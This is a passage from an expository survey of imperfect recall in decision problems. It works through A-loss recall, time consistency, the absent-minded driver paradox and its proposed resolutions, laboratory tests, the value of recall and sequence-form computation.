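The middle column shows what A-loss recall preserves. Kaneko and Kline prove that mixed strategies fully make up for the lack of perfect recall if and only if the agent has A-loss recall. This is because an agent that knows its plan can work out what it did. Suppose it has forgotten which button it pressed but remembers that the coin landed heads. If it knows that its plan was to press a after heads, it can infer that it pressed a.

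An agent that has forgotten how the coin landed can work it out only under some plans. If its plan was "a after heads, b after tails", it can infer the result from the button it pressed. If its plan was "always press a", it can't, so no mixed strategy lets this agent always press a and always guess correctly. An agent with A-loss recall can recover what it has forgotten under every plan.

A-loss recall doesn't preserve Kuhn's equivalence. An agent that has forgotten which button it pressed still can't use separate lotteries to correlate its guess with that button. If it randomised when choosing the button, it can know the probabilities it used without knowing which button it pressed. According to Kaneko and Kline, behaviour strategies never fully make up for a lack of perfect recall.

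The condition also matters when nobody randomises. *Perfect recall and the informational contents of strategies in extensive games* shows that a game without chance moves has a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium for every assignment of payoffs only if A-loss holds.

Perfect recall implies A-loss recall, which in turn rules out absent-mindedness. A problem without A-loss recall may satisfy it after its decisions are reordered. One of Gimbert and colleagues' examples has the same information sets as the version of the coin example in which the agent has forgotten both the coin and the button. The agent's guess can't depend on either, so the order can be changed to have the agent guess first, forget the guess, see the coin and then press a button. Every behaviour strategy keeps the same expected payoff, but the agent now forgets only its own earlier action.

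Reordering alone doesn't help if the agent has forgotten only the coin, because its guess may depend on the button. One can instead have the agent choose a guess for each button before it sees the coin, then forget both guesses, see the coin and press a button. The new tree has A-loss recall and the same expected payoffs, but 16 outcomes instead of eight. Gimbert and colleagues prove that an equivalent problem with A-loss recall exists whenever there is no absent-mindedness, although it may be exponentially larger. With ten buttons, for example, the agent would have to choose among 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of guesses.

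## Forgetting, consistency over time and the absent-minded driver

An agent can choose its whole plan at the start, but it carries the plan out one decision at a time. A plan is *time consistent* if, at every decision, the rest of the plan is still the best the agent can do.

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, make this precise. Suppose the agent follows the plan *s* and reaches the information set *I*. It then believes that it is at the move *x* with probability

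μ(*x*) = *P*(*x* | *s*) / Σ *P*(*y* | *s*),

where *y* runs over all the moves in *I*. The plan is time consistent if, given these beliefs, no other plan for the rest of the problem has a higher expected payoff at any information set that the agent can reach under *s*. If no path passes through *I* twice, the denominator is the probability of reaching *I*, and the formula is Bayes' rule.

### Why a good plan stays good under perfect recall

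Under perfect recall, a plan is best at the start exactly when it is time consistent. To see why the best plan is time consistent, split its expected payoff into two parts:

*U*(*s*) = Σ *P*(*z* | *s*) · *u*(*z*) + *P*(*I* | *s*) · *U*(*s* | *I*).

The sum covers the outcomes whose paths miss *I*, and *U*(*s* | *I*) is the expected payoff once the agent has reached *I*.

Suppose that the agent, at *I*, finds a better way to continue. It changes its choices only at *I* and at information sets that can come later. Under perfect recall, every move in those later sets comes after *I*, because the agent still remembers having been there. The change therefore doesn't affect paths that miss *I* or the probability of reaching *I*. It only raises *U*(*s* | *I*), so *U*(*s*) rises too. The agent could have made the same change at the start, so *s* was not the best plan.

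For example, an agent with full memory that always presses a and guesses heads can raise its payoff at Ta from 0 to 1 by guessing tails there. It reaches Ta with probability 1/2, so making this change in advance raises the plan's value from 1/2 to 1.

Conversely, a time-consistent plan is best at the start. On every path where the agent makes a decision, there is an information set where it makes its first one. The agent cannot influence which of these first information sets it reaches, and under perfect recall it knows there that it has not decided before. A time-consistent plan is the best way to continue from each of these sets, so no other plan can do better overall.

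This result holds under weaker conditions than perfect recall. Piccione and Rubinstein prove it for any problem without absent-mindedness that meets one condition. If the paths to two moves in the same information set separate at a chance move, the agent must have passed through the same information sets on both paths. An agent that forgets only the button meets this condition, because the paths to Ha and Hb separate at its own move H. An agent that forgets the coin violates it, because the paths to Ha and Ta separate at the coin toss and then pass through different information sets, {H} and {T}.

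### Seeing the coin and then forgetting it

In a variant of this example, a decision that affects the payoff replaces the button. The agent sees how the coin landed and can stop for a payoff of 2. If it continues, it forgets the result and then has to guess it, getting 3 if it is right and −3 if it is wrong. If it remembered the result, it would always continue and get 3.

| After heads | After tails | Guess | Expected payoff |
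|---|---|---|---|
| stop | stop | either | 2 |
| continue | stop | heads | 2.5 |
| continue | stop | tails | −0.5 |
| stop | continue | heads | −0.5 |
| stop | continue | tails | 2.5 |
| continue | continue | either | 0 |

Suppose the agent adopts the plan "continue after heads, stop after tails, guess heads". This plan and its mirror image are both optimal. If the coin lands tails, stopping as planned gives the agent 2, but continuing and guessing tails would give it 3. The optimal plan is therefore not time consistent.

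The proof for perfect recall fails here because the guess belongs to an information set that also lies on the heads paths. Changing the decisions after tails to "continue and guess tails" raises the payoff after tails from 2 to 3 but lowers the payoff after heads from 3 to −3. The resulting complete plan is worth 0. An agent that has just seen tails ignores the loss after heads because it knows the coin didn't land heads.

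### Can the agent change a later decision?

This conflict depends on the assumption that an agent that has seen tails can still change its guess. A common reply is that the agent controls only its current decision. After tails, it can decide to continue, but it will then reach the guess without remembering the coin. Its plan is to continue only after heads, so it will guess heads and lose 3. Stopping gives it 2, so it should stop. After heads, continuing gives 3 and stopping gives 2, so it should continue. At the guess, it infers from its plan that the coin landed heads, so it should guess heads. It therefore never gains by changing only its current decision.

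In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, a reply to several comments, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) report that Battigalli defended a version of this view in 1997. In this version, an agent can change its current action and its choices at information sets that the original plan would never reach. It cannot change its choices at later information sets that the plan does reach, because it would have no way of knowing there that it had changed its mind.

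Piccione and Rubinstein accept this for some teams but not in general. An officer watching a battlefield may be unable to describe the enemy's position to the artillery but still able to send the order to fire. Similarly, a person may forget a long report but remember what they decided after reading it. One can answer that an agent that remembers the instruction "guess tails" hasn't fully forgotten the coin, since it gives itself that instruction only after tails. On this view, the tree should have separate information sets for guesses made under different instructions. Either way, the modeller has to say whether the agent can carry a decision forward.

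Checking one decision at a time also fails to rule out some bad plans. Suppose the agent plans always to stop, and to guess at random if it ever has to guess. Continuing is then worth 0, so it stops and gets 2. It could get 2.5, but only by changing two decisions together.

An agent who forgets can keep a bad plan even under the stricter test, which lets them change everything that follows. Suppose a traveller meets two checkpoints, A and B, in an order set by an unseen coin. At each one, the traveller doesn't know whether they have already passed the other. Quitting at the first checkpoint they meet gives a payoff of 2, quitting at the second gives −1, and passing both gives 1. The best plan is to quit at whichever checkpoint they reach, which always gives 2. Now suppose the traveller plans never to quit. At A, they believe with probability 1/2 that they have already passed B, so quitting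 is worth ½ · 2 + ½ · (−1) = 0.5. Passing is worth 1, so they keep to the worse plan. This happens because their beliefs at A depend on what they planned to do at B. Piccione and Rubinstein give an example with the same structure.

### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example is about an absent-minded driver who sits in a bar, planning the trip home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0) and the second leads home (payoff 4). A driver who takes neither spends the night at a motel (payoff 1). The two intersections look the same, and at the second the driver doesn't remember having passed the first.

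Both intersections lie on the path to the motel and belong to one information set, so the driver has only two pure strategies. "Exit" gives a payoff of 0 and "continue" gives 1. A mixed strategy picks one of these at random in advance, so its expected payoff is at most 1. No pure or mixed strategy gets the driver home, because that requires continuing at one intersection and exiting at the other.

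A driver who tosses a coin at each intersection can do better. If they continue with probability *p* each time, they get home with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and reach the motel with probability *p*². The expected payoff is

4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

A fair coin gives 1.25. The maximum is at *p* = 2/3, where the expected payoff is 4/3.

Only absent-mindedness can make randomising strictly better than every pure plan when an agent faces only chance. Piccione and Rubinstein credit this result to Isbell (1957). If no path returns to an information set, the expected payoff is linear in the probabilities used there, so the agent loses nothing by putting all the probability on the best action. If a path does return, the same probability is multiplied by itself, as in *p*². In the absent-minded driver example, no mixed strategy is equivalent to continuing with probability 2/3, so even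 the direction of Kuhn's theorem that doesn't need perfect recall fails.

### What changes at an intersection

Suppose first that the driver can't randomise. In the bar they decide to continue, which gives a payoff of 1. On the road they reach an intersection, as they knew they would. A driver who always continues passes both intersections on every trip, so they think each is equally likely. Exiting now seems to be worth ½ · 0 + ½ · 4 = 2, so they want to change the plan. But a driver who exits whenever they reason this way would never reach the second intersection. They must then be at the first, where they should continue, and the same reasoning starts again.

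Piccione and Rubinstein see a conflict here between two principles. One is that an agent should keep to its plan unless it learns something new or its preferences change. The other is that an agent should always maximise its expected payoff given its current beliefs.

Randomising doesn't remove the conflict. Suppose the driver plans to continue with probability 2/3. Over 900 trips, they would pass the first intersection 900 times and reach the second 600 times, so they believe that they are at the first with probability 900/1500 = 3/5. Suppose they now choose a new *p* for this intersection and any later one. If α is the probability of being at the first intersection, the expected payoff is

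α(4*p* − 3*p*²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3*p*),

because a driver at the second intersection gets 4 by exiting and 1 by continuing. The best choice is *p* = (7α − 3)/(6α), or 0 if this is negative. For α = 3/5 it is 1/3. The driver thinks that the change raises the expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8.

But a driver who continues with probability 1/3 at both intersections averages only 4/3 − 1/3 = 1 per trip. The figure of 1.8 combines a payoff of 1 if the driver is at the first intersection with a payoff of 3 if they are at the second. The payoff of 3 applies only to trips on which the driver passes the first intersection with the old probability of 2/3 and then changes the plan at the second. A driver who reasons the same way at both intersections would have changed the plan at the first.

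One can also look for a *p* that the driver would not want to change. The driver then believes he is at the first intersection with probability α = 1/(1 + *p*), and substituting this into the formula for the best choice gives *p* = 4/9. Exiting with probability 5/9 is therefore the only time-consistent strategy. Its expected payoff at the start is 32/27, about 1.19, which is lower than that of the best plan.

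### Counting visits or counting trips

The belief of 3/5 comes from weighting every visit to an intersection equally. Piccione and Rubinstein also consider weighting every trip equally and splitting each trip's weight evenly among its intersections. A trip ends at the first exit with probability 1/3, in which case it includes one intersection. Otherwise it includes two. The driver's belief in being at the first is then 1/3 + ½ · 2/3 = 2/3. The conflict remains, because the best new *p* is 5/12.

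An agent who counts trips can accept a series of bets that loses money on average. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a traveller passes one intersection or two, and the traveller can't tell the intersections apart. A traveller who counts trips believes with probability 1/2 that they are on the one-intersection route, so at every intersection they accept a bet that wins $1.10 on that route and loses $1 on the other. But on the longer route they take the bet twice and lose $2, so their expected result is ½ · 1.10 − ½ · 2 = −$0.45. A traveller who counts visits gives the one-intersection route a probability of only 1/3 and refuses the bet. Philosophers call this the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a coin decides whether a person wakes once or twice without remembering any earlier waking. Piccione and Rubinstein have no firm view on which belief is right.

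### Re-choosing only the present action

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) argue that planning and acting involve different considerations but that the example contains no inconsistency. According to Piccione and Rubinstein's reply, Aumann, Hart and Perry insist that the driver can determine only the action at the current intersection, and that the driver knows that whatever reasoning applies at one intersection must also apply at the other.

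Let *q* be the probability that the driver continues at the other intersection. The driver believes they are at the first intersection with probability 1/(1 + *q*), and compares exiting with continuing at the current intersection only.

| *q* | Belief in being at the first | Exit now | Continue now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 3/4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 2/3 | 3/5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |

The driver prefers to continue if *q* is below 2/3 and to exit if it is above 2/3. They are indifferent only at *q* = 2/3, so only then are they willing to randomise as they expect to at the other intersection. Randomising with this probability is also the best plan from the bar.

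The match follows from how the planning payoff, 4*p* − 3*p*², changes with *p*. Raising *p* slightly at the first intersection alone changes the expected payoff at the rate 4 − 3*p*. Raising it at the second alone changes it at the rate −3*p*, since the driver gets there with probability *p* and loses 3 by continuing. These rates add up to 4 − 6*p*, the derivative of the planning payoff. A driver who counts visits weighs the same gains and losses at an intersection and finds that continuing is better than exiting by (4 − 6*p*)/(1 + *p*), which is zero at the same *p* as the derivative. Piccione and Rubinstein prove in general that every best plan passes this test, which they call *modified multiself consistency*. The result depends on counting visits. With the belief of 2/3 that comes from counting trips, continuing would be worth 5/3 and exiting only 4/3.

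Passing the test doesn't make a plan good. If the payoffs are changed to 1 at the first exit, 0 at the second and 2 at the motel, always continuing is best and gives 2. But a driver who expects to exit at the other intersection should exit at this one too, so "always exit" passes with a payoff of 1. Continuing with probability *p* = 1/4 also passes, although its payoff of 0.875 is the lowest that any *p* can give, because the test only requires that a small change in *p* bring no first-order gain.

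Wei Dai makes a related objection in a forum post also titled *The Absent-Minded Driver*. The driver could remember the best plan, or work it out again at each intersection, and follow it without ever needing the probability of being at the first intersection. Wei Dai favours updateless decision theory, under which an agent should follow the policy that looks best before it observes anything. Piccione and Rubinstein also regard commitment to the best plan as the right rule of behaviour. But that rule doesn't explain what is wrong with the driver's reasoning on the road, while Aumann and colleagues' analysis offers an explanation.

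### Why the trip looks better from the road

Under the best plan, the driver expects 4/3 in the bar but 1.6 at an intersection, so on the road they would refuse an offer that they thought fair in the bar. Of 900 trips, 300 end at the first exit with a payoff of 0, 200 end at home with 4 and 400 end at the motel with 1. The average per trip is 1200/900 = 4/3. The average over the 1,500 visits to intersections is 2400/1500 = 1.6, because each trip that reaches the second intersection is counted twice.

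Aumann, Hart and Perry show in *The Forgetful Passenger* that such a shift can be reasonable. A passenger rides with a driver who continues with probability 1/2 at each of two intersections. At each intersection the passenger can buy a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car takes neither exit. The probability of this is 1/4 at the start, so a ticket is worth only $25. At an intersection, the passenger puts the probability at 2/3 · 1/4 + 1/3 · 1/2 = 1/3, so a ticket is worth about $33. Buying at every intersection has an expected gain of ½ · (−30) + ¼ · (−60) + ¼ · 140 = $5, because the passenger holds two winning tickets whenever the car gets past both exits, whereas the driver gets the payoff of the trip only once.

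The same distinction matters for a more recent proposal in *Rational updating at the crossroads* (Milano and Perea, 2023), which lets the driver be uncertain about both the destination and the current time, and rules out having already left at the first exit. The expected payoff at an intersection is then (8*p* − 6*p*²)/(1 + *p*), which is largest at about *p* = 0.53. Milano and Perea argue that only this choice protects the driver from a series of bets that guarantees a loss. A commenter on Wei Dai's post derived the same formula but objected to maximising it because it counts trips through both intersections twice. A driver who continues with probability 0.53 averages about 1.28 per trip, less than the 1.33 from the best plan.

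### Two agents in a random order

Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, argues that one can and should model decision problems so that no path passes through an information set twice. Gilboa models the driver as two agents with the same payoffs. A chance move selects, with equal probability, which of them acts at the first intersection. Each agent makes at most one decision, doesn't know which intersection it is at, and takes the other's behaviour as given.

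If the other agent continues with probability *p*, exiting is worth 2*p* and continuing is worth 2 − *p*. These are equal at *p* = 2/3, so the only equilibrium in which both agents behave alike is again the driver's best plan at the bar.

In another equilibrium, one agent always exits and the other always continues. If the agent that continues acts first, the driver gets home. Otherwise, the driver reaches the disastrous area. The expected payoff is 2, which the original driver can't achieve. Piccione and Rubinstein take this as a sign that Gilboa has changed the problem. They also doubt that anyone would think of the trip as a game between two selves, each of which might act first.

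Milano and Perea offer another reformulation, in which an absent-minded driver may fail to notice an exit and so drive past it. A driver who plans to leave then gets home if they miss only the first exit. Suppose this has probability 0.3, and missing both exits has probability 0.1. Planning to leave is worth 4 · 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.3, compared with 1 for continuing. A driver who sees an exit learns that they haven't missed both, which raises the value of leaving to 1.2/0.9, or about 1.33. Seeing an exit doesn't reverse the plan, whatever the probabilities. But this model leaves out the point of the original story, that the driver has to act at an exit without knowing which one it is.

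### What the driver remembers of the plan

Information sets describe which moves an agent can't tell apart, but not what it knows about its own strategy. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern drew attention to this gap in 1997 and proposed a model that explicitly represents what agents know about the strategies they use. In the absent-minded driver problem, it matters whether a driver who changes the plan at the first intersection will follow the old plan or the new one at the second.

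Halpern also examined a rule under which an agent reconsiders its plan only the first time it reaches an information set. The driver then knows that any reconsideration happens at the first intersection, so α = 1 and the best new *p* is 2/3, as planned. Piccione and Rubinstein find this hard to justify. A driver who wants to change the plan could perhaps infer that this must be their first chance to do so, but a driver who decides to keep the plan may well be at the second intersection, having also kept it at the first.

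Piccione and Rubinstein's general reply is that all these solutions add assumptions that the tree doesn't contain. Aumann and colleagues rule out the driver controlling the choice at the other intersection because that would take a mysterious psychic process. Piccione and Rubinstein ask in return what process would convince a driver that changing their mind now is no evidence of what they will do later in identical circumstances.

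They add another version of the puzzle, in which a program computes the rational strategy at each intersection. The driver can type Y to follow it, or N to replace the program with one that continues with some other probability *p*\*. A rational driver should apparently always type Y, but typing N has a higher expected payoff for some values of *p*\* if the program recommends the best plan and the driver believes that they would have typed Y at any earlier intersection. Only the strategy of exiting with probability 5/9 always passes this test, and Piccione and Rubinstein note that other tests that it fails are easy to find. They conclude that "decision theory and game theory cannot give sharp answers" here.

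That conclusion seems too broad when applied to the choice of a plan. If the driver must use the same lottery at both intersections, the best probability of continuing is 2/3, and none of the analyses changes that calculation. The tree alone doesn't determine which parts of their own behaviour a driver already on the road should treat as fixed, and that question remains open.

### Why the outcome-set account excludes the driver

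The driver's tree has three outcomes: disaster, home and motel. All three are possible at the first intersection, but only home and motel are possible at the second. Suppose "exit" and "continue" are each a single choice, available at both intersections. "Exit" must contain disaster and home, the results of exiting at the first and second intersections. "Continue" must contain home and motel, the outcomes still possible after continuing at the first. Both choices then contain home, but two choices on the same menu must be disjoint. The outcome-set account therefore does not allow such a tree.

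Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger count this against the example. They argue that the usual tree confuses nodes with outcomes, because it treats "continue" as leading only to the motel even though home is still possible after the first intersection. They also ask why an agent should regard an outcome as possible if its own choice can prevent it. For the driver, home is still possible at the first intersection, yet either pure plan rules it out.

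Rapsch treats the "Heraclitus property", which rules out repeat visits to an information set, as a formal feature of stochastic extensive forms (decision forests with agents, information and choices added), not as a claim that nobody is ever absent-minded. Rapsch represents the driver's story with Gilboa's two agents. A scenario specifies which agent comes first and the private random signal each can use to randomise. Agent 1's choice "exit" contains disaster in the scenarios where agent 1 comes first and home in those where it comes second. The choices on each menu are now disjoint within every scenario, and both agents have perfect recall because each decides only once.

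The account can therefore describe something close to the story, but the translation adds the equilibrium worth 2. One can avoid that by having the driver choose *p* in the bar and leaving both intersections to chance. The outcome-set account can express this tree, and its best choice is *p* = 2/3. But the driver then makes no decision on the road, so the question of changing the plan can't come up.

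The exclusion therefore limits the account. It cannot describe an agent that faces the same decision twice on one path and must treat it the same way each time, although a graph with information sets can do so easily. In return, the account guarantees that for every outcome, some combination of pure plans leads to it. The driver's tree lacks this property, which explains much of its strangeness.

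### Laboratory tests

Huck and Müller (2000), in *Absent-minded drivers in the lab*, argued that standard experimental methods cannot make people absent-minded, so they tested Gilboa's version with pairs of people who each got the same payoff. Each person chose without knowing whether their decision applied to the first or the second exit. When the experimenters repeatedly re-paired people at random, behaviour strongly supported the equilibrium that matches the best plan. Deck and Sarangi (2006), in *Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab*, report that when the same two people played together repeatedly, one learned to exit and the other to continue. They also point out that each person in a pair risks someone else's money, which may affect the choice.

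Deck and Sarangi tried to produce real absent-mindedness by dividing people's attention. Their 54 participants used handheld computers in busy places such as a student union. In each of 30 five-second periods, participants saw a road map with three payoffs and chose to exit or stay, while also matching letters for 10 cents each. Every map appeared twice, with the first decision applying to the first exit and the second decision to the second exit.

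Participants then took a memory test. Excluding the maps from the first and last periods, they correctly identified an average of 7.53 out of 14 maps as seen or new, compared with 7 expected from guessing. They recognised 63% of the maps they had seen but wrongly thought they had seen 55% of the new ones. Finally, participants made plans for four maps without time pressure, choosing either to exit or to stay at both exits.

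One map had payoffs of 1, 5 and 2 dollars, which are the driver's payoffs plus 1. On this map, 65% of participants took the first exit, and 54% planned to stay but ended up at the first exit. On a similar map with payoffs of 2, 5 and 3, 57% planned to stay but ended up at the first exit. Deck and Sarangi conclude that many participants behaved as the paradox suggests.

The comparison with participants' plans is weaker than it looks, because participants couldn't randomise in the planning phase. Someone who followed the best plan for the first of these maps would exit with probability 1/3 at each sighting. The same person would choose to stay if restricted to pure plans, and so would appear to break their plan a third of the time. Comparing the decisions with each theory's predictions is more informative. The table gives the probability of exiting under the best plan and under the time-consistent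 strategy, calculated as for the original driver.

| Payoffs: first exit, second exit, end | Best plan | Time-consistent strategy | Participants who took the first exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 2 | 33% | 56% | 65% |
| 2, 5, 3 | 25% | 50% | 77% |
| 3, 5, 1 | 75% | 83% | 69% |
| 2, 4, 1 | 67% | 78% | 65% |
| 1, 4, 3 | 0% | 0% | 36% |
| 2, 5, 4 | 0% | 0% | 64% |

On the first two maps, participants exited far more often than the best plan requires, in the direction the paradox predicts. But on five of the six maps, between 64% and 77% of participants took the first exit, even though the best plan ranges from never exiting to exiting three times out of four. The last two maps differ only by one dollar at every destination, so anyone who maximises expected payoff should treat them alike. Deck and Sarangi call the result on the last map perplexing. The frequent exits on the first two maps may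 therefore come more from a general tendency to exit under time pressure than from reasoning about which intersection the driver has reached.

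## What memory is worth and how it affects computation

An absent-minded driver who could tell the two exits apart would get home every time, for a payoff of 4 instead of at most 4/3 on average. In the coin example, most kinds of forgetting do not lower the payoff.

| Version | Best expected payoff | A plan that achieves it |
|---|---|---|
| Full memory | 1 | press a, then guess what the coin showed |
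| Coin forgotten | 1 | press a after heads and b after tails, then guess heads after a and tails after b |
| Button forgotten | 1 | press a, then guess what the coin showed |
| Both forgotten | 1/2 | any plan |

An agent that is about to forget the result of a coin toss can record it in its choice of button, but it can infer the result later only if it remembers which button it pressed.

This only works if there are enough buttons. With a three-sided die instead of a coin, an agent with two buttons could make only two different guesses, so it would be right at most 2/3 of the time. Storing information may also reduce the agent's payoff, for example by *c* whenever it presses b. An agent that stores the coin flip then gets 1 − *c*/2 on average, because it presses b half the time. Always pressing a gets 1/2 on average, so storing the flip is better if *c* is less than 1. With full memory the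 agent would always press a and get 1, so memory is worth *c*/2, up to a maximum of 1/2.

### More information never hurts an agent that faces only chance

Splitting an information set in two gives the agent more information without removing any of its plans, since it can still make the same choice in both parts. Its best expected payoff therefore can't fall. For example, the 8 plans of the agent that forgets both the coin and the button are among the 16 of the agent that forgets only the coin, and these are among the 64 plans available with full memory. Comparing pure plans is enough because, without absent-mindedness, some pure plan is always optimal.

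Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, define the *value of recall* as the best payoff with perfect recall divided by the best payoff without it. For the driver it is 4 divided by 4/3, which is 3. Suppose instead that a driver passes ten identical exits and gets 1 for leaving at the tenth and 0 otherwise. With perfect recall the driver gets 1. Without it, the best strategy is to continue with probability 0.9 at each exit, which gives 0.9⁹ · 0.1, or about 0.039. The value of recall is then about 26, and it grows without limit as one adds exits.

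### The largest gain over all payoffs

Memory may be worthless for one set of payoffs and valuable for another. Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *What You Earn from What You Learn*, therefore look for the largest gain that extra information can bring under any payoffs that are not negative. They assume that there is no absent-mindedness. If *V*(*v*) is the best expected payoff with the original information sets and *V*′(*v*) is the best with the finer ones, they study

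max *V*′(*v*) / *V*(*v*),

where *v* runs over all assignments of non-negative payoffs to outcomes, except the one that makes every payoff zero. If this number is small, the extra information can't help much, whatever the agent's goals turn out to be.

The largest gain from finer information depends on which outcomes a plan that uses it can lead to. Two of these outcomes *conflict* if their paths pass through the same original information set but make different choices there, so no plan with the original information can lead to both. Each outcome has a weight, equal to its payoff times the probability of the chance events on its path. The expected payoff of the plan with finer information is the total weight of all its outcomes. A plan with the original information can only get the weight of a group of these outcomes in which no two conflict. In a graph with lines between conflicting outcomes,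 the largest possible ratio between the two totals is the graph's *fractional chromatic number*. Berker and colleagues prove that the largest gain is the maximum of this number over all plans that use the finer information.

In the coin example, each plan with full memory leads to one outcome after heads and one after tails. If the agent forgets the coin, HaH and TaT conflict because they require different guesses at {Ha, Ta}, so the largest gain is 2. The gain reaches 2 if only HaH and TaT have payoff 1, because the agent must then press a every time and can't use the button to record the coin. If the agent forgets only the button, no outcome after heads conflicts with one after tails, because their paths share no information set. The largest gain is then 1, so forgetting the button never lowers the payoff the agent can achieve, whatever the payoffs are. If the agent forgets both, the largest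 gain is 2 again.

The value of recall need not be a whole number. Suppose chance picks one of five branches arranged in a ring, and the agent sees which one at a first move that has no effect. It then answers two yes-or-no questions, one shared with each neighbouring branch. Neighbouring branches require opposite answers to the question they share, and the agent gets a payoff of 1 only if both its answers are right. With perfect recall it always gets 1. If it forgets the branch and sees only the question, it can't succeed on two neighbouring branches, so it succeeds on at most two of the five. Its best payoff is then 2/5, and the value of recall is 5/2.

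When an agent with perfect recall is given perfect information, the largest factor by which its expected payoff can grow is always a whole number. Berker and colleagues illustrate this with a buyer who can't tell a good used car from a bad one. Buying good cars and declining bad ones requires different choices at one information set, so an inspection can at most double the buyer's expected payoff.

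Deciding whether perfect information can bring a gain of at least a given size is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a proposed proof of "yes" can be checked quickly, and the NP-complete questions are the hardest in this class. The corresponding question about the value of recall is whether there are payoffs and a plan with perfect recall such that every plan of the forgetful agent does worse by the required factor. This question is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ. Even when the payoffs and the plan are given, checking every forgetful plan is hard. Under the standard assumption that the polynomial hierarchy doesn't collapse, computing the value of recall is strictly harder than computing the value of perfect information.

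### When forgetting pays

In a game with opponents, a player who gets more information can still follow its old plans, but those plans may earn a different payoff because opponents who know the player is better informed may change what they do.

Schlegel and Sun give an example that they credit to Wei Dai. A customer visits a shop on two days and wants one unit each day. The customer is willing to pay the same amount on both days, and the seller knows only that this amount is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. In equilibrium, a seller who remembers the first day charges 0.30 at first. On the second day, the seller charges 0.60 if the customer bought and 0.30 if not. Customers don't want to reveal that they would pay more, so they buy on the first day only if they are willing to pay at least 0.60. The seller's expected revenue is

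0.4 · (0.30 + 0.60) + 0.3 · 0.30 = 0.45.

The second term comes from customers who are willing to pay between 0.30 and 0.60 and buy only on the second day.

If the seller forgets the customer overnight, and the customer knows this, the best price is 0.50 on both days. Half of all customers buy twice, so the expected revenue is 0.50. A seller who remembers can't earn as much by promising to charge 0.50 twice. After a day without a sale, this seller would want to lower the price to 0.25, so a customer willing to pay 0.60 would do better to wait. Forgetting makes the promise credible, but it lowers the customer's expected surplus (the amount they would have been willing to pay minus the price) from 0.325 to 0.25, and this loss is larger than the seller's gain.

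Sometimes forgetting helps only if a whole group does it. In another of Schlegel and Sun's examples, a gang extorts a different business each day and kills owners who offer too little, to frighten the others. An owner gains nothing by being the only one to forget the murders, because the gang still wants to maintain its reputation. If all the owners forget together and the gang sees this, there is an equilibrium in which they offer little and the gang accepts.

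Both examples require the other side to know about the forgetting. If customers couldn't tell whether the seller had forgotten them, they would still have a reason to hide what they are willing to pay.

### One weight for each sequence of choices

Perfect recall also makes it easier to compute good plans. One can solve a game by listing every player's plans in a table, but the number of plans may grow exponentially with the size of the game tree. *Efficient Computation of Behavior Strategies* (von Stengel, 1996) proposes the *sequence form*, whose size grows only linearly. Romanovskii had already described the idea in 1962.

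A *sequence* is a list of the agent's own choices on the way to a node, and the empty list ∅ counts as one. Each sequence σ gets a weight *q*(σ), the probability that the agent makes all the choices in σ if chance and the other agents allow it. Under perfect recall, the same sequence σ(*I*) leads to every move in an information set *I*. The weights must be non-negative and satisfy

*q*(∅) = 1 and Σ *q*(σ(*I*), *c*) = *q*(σ(*I*)) for every information set *I*,

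where *c* runs over the choices at *I*, and (σ(*I*), *c*) is the sequence σ(*I*) followed by *c*. In words, the agent starts with a total probability of 1 and divides it among its choices at each information set.

With full memory, we can name each non-empty sequence in the coin example after the node it leads to. The agent then has 13 weights, one for the empty sequence, four for the button choices and eight for the guesses. They satisfy seven equations:

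| Where the agent is | Equation |
|---|---|
| Start | *q*(∅) = 1 |
| H | *q*(Ha) + *q*(Hb) = *q*(∅) |
| T | *q*(Ta) + *q*(Tb) = *q*(∅) |
| Ha | *q*(HaH) + *q*(HaT) = *q*(Ha) |
| Hb | *q*(HbH) + *q*(HbT) = *q*(Hb) |
| Ta | *q*(TaH) + *q*(TaT) = *q*(Ta) |
| Tb | *q*(TbH) + *q*(TbT) = *q*(Tb) |

The expected payoff, ½[*q*(HaH) + *q*(HbH) + *q*(TaT) + *q*(TbT)], is linear in the weights. As in the proof of Kuhn's theorem, the probability of a sequence's last choice under a behaviour strategy is the sequence's weight divided by the weight of the sequence one choice shorter.

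These 13 weights replace the 64 plans, and the advantage grows quickly with the number of information sets. An agent with perfect recall and ten information sets, each with two choices, needs 21 weights and 11 equations instead of 1,024 plans.

A single agent with perfect recall can also find its best plan by working backwards from the end of the tree. The sequence form matters more when there are two players with opposed interests. Etessami (2014), in *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium*, reports that Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo showed in the 1990s that linear programming can solve such games in polynomial time if both players have perfect recall. Linear programming is the standard method for maximising a linear function under linear constraints.

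If the agent forgets the coin, different sequences lead to Ha and Ta, although both moves are in one information set. The agent must guess heads with the same probability at both, so its weights have to satisfy

*q*(HaH) · *q*(Ta) = *q*(TaH) · *q*(Ha).

This equation multiplies weights together, so linear programming no longer applies.

### Payoffs as polynomials

As before, suppose the agent that forgets the coin presses a with probability *h* after heads and *t* after tails, then guesses heads with probability *u* after a and *v* after b. Its expected payoff is the polynomial

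*W* = ½(1 + *hu* − *hv* − *tu* + *tv*).

With full memory, the sequence form replaces each product of probabilities with a single weight. That doesn't work here because *u* appears in products with both *h* and *t*, so the products depend on each other.

Algorithms that improve a plan in small steps can also stop short of the best payoff when they work with polynomials. If all four probabilities are 1/2, *W* is 1/2, and changing any one probability leaves *W* the same. An algorithm that follows the slope of *W* would stay there, although the best payoff is 1.

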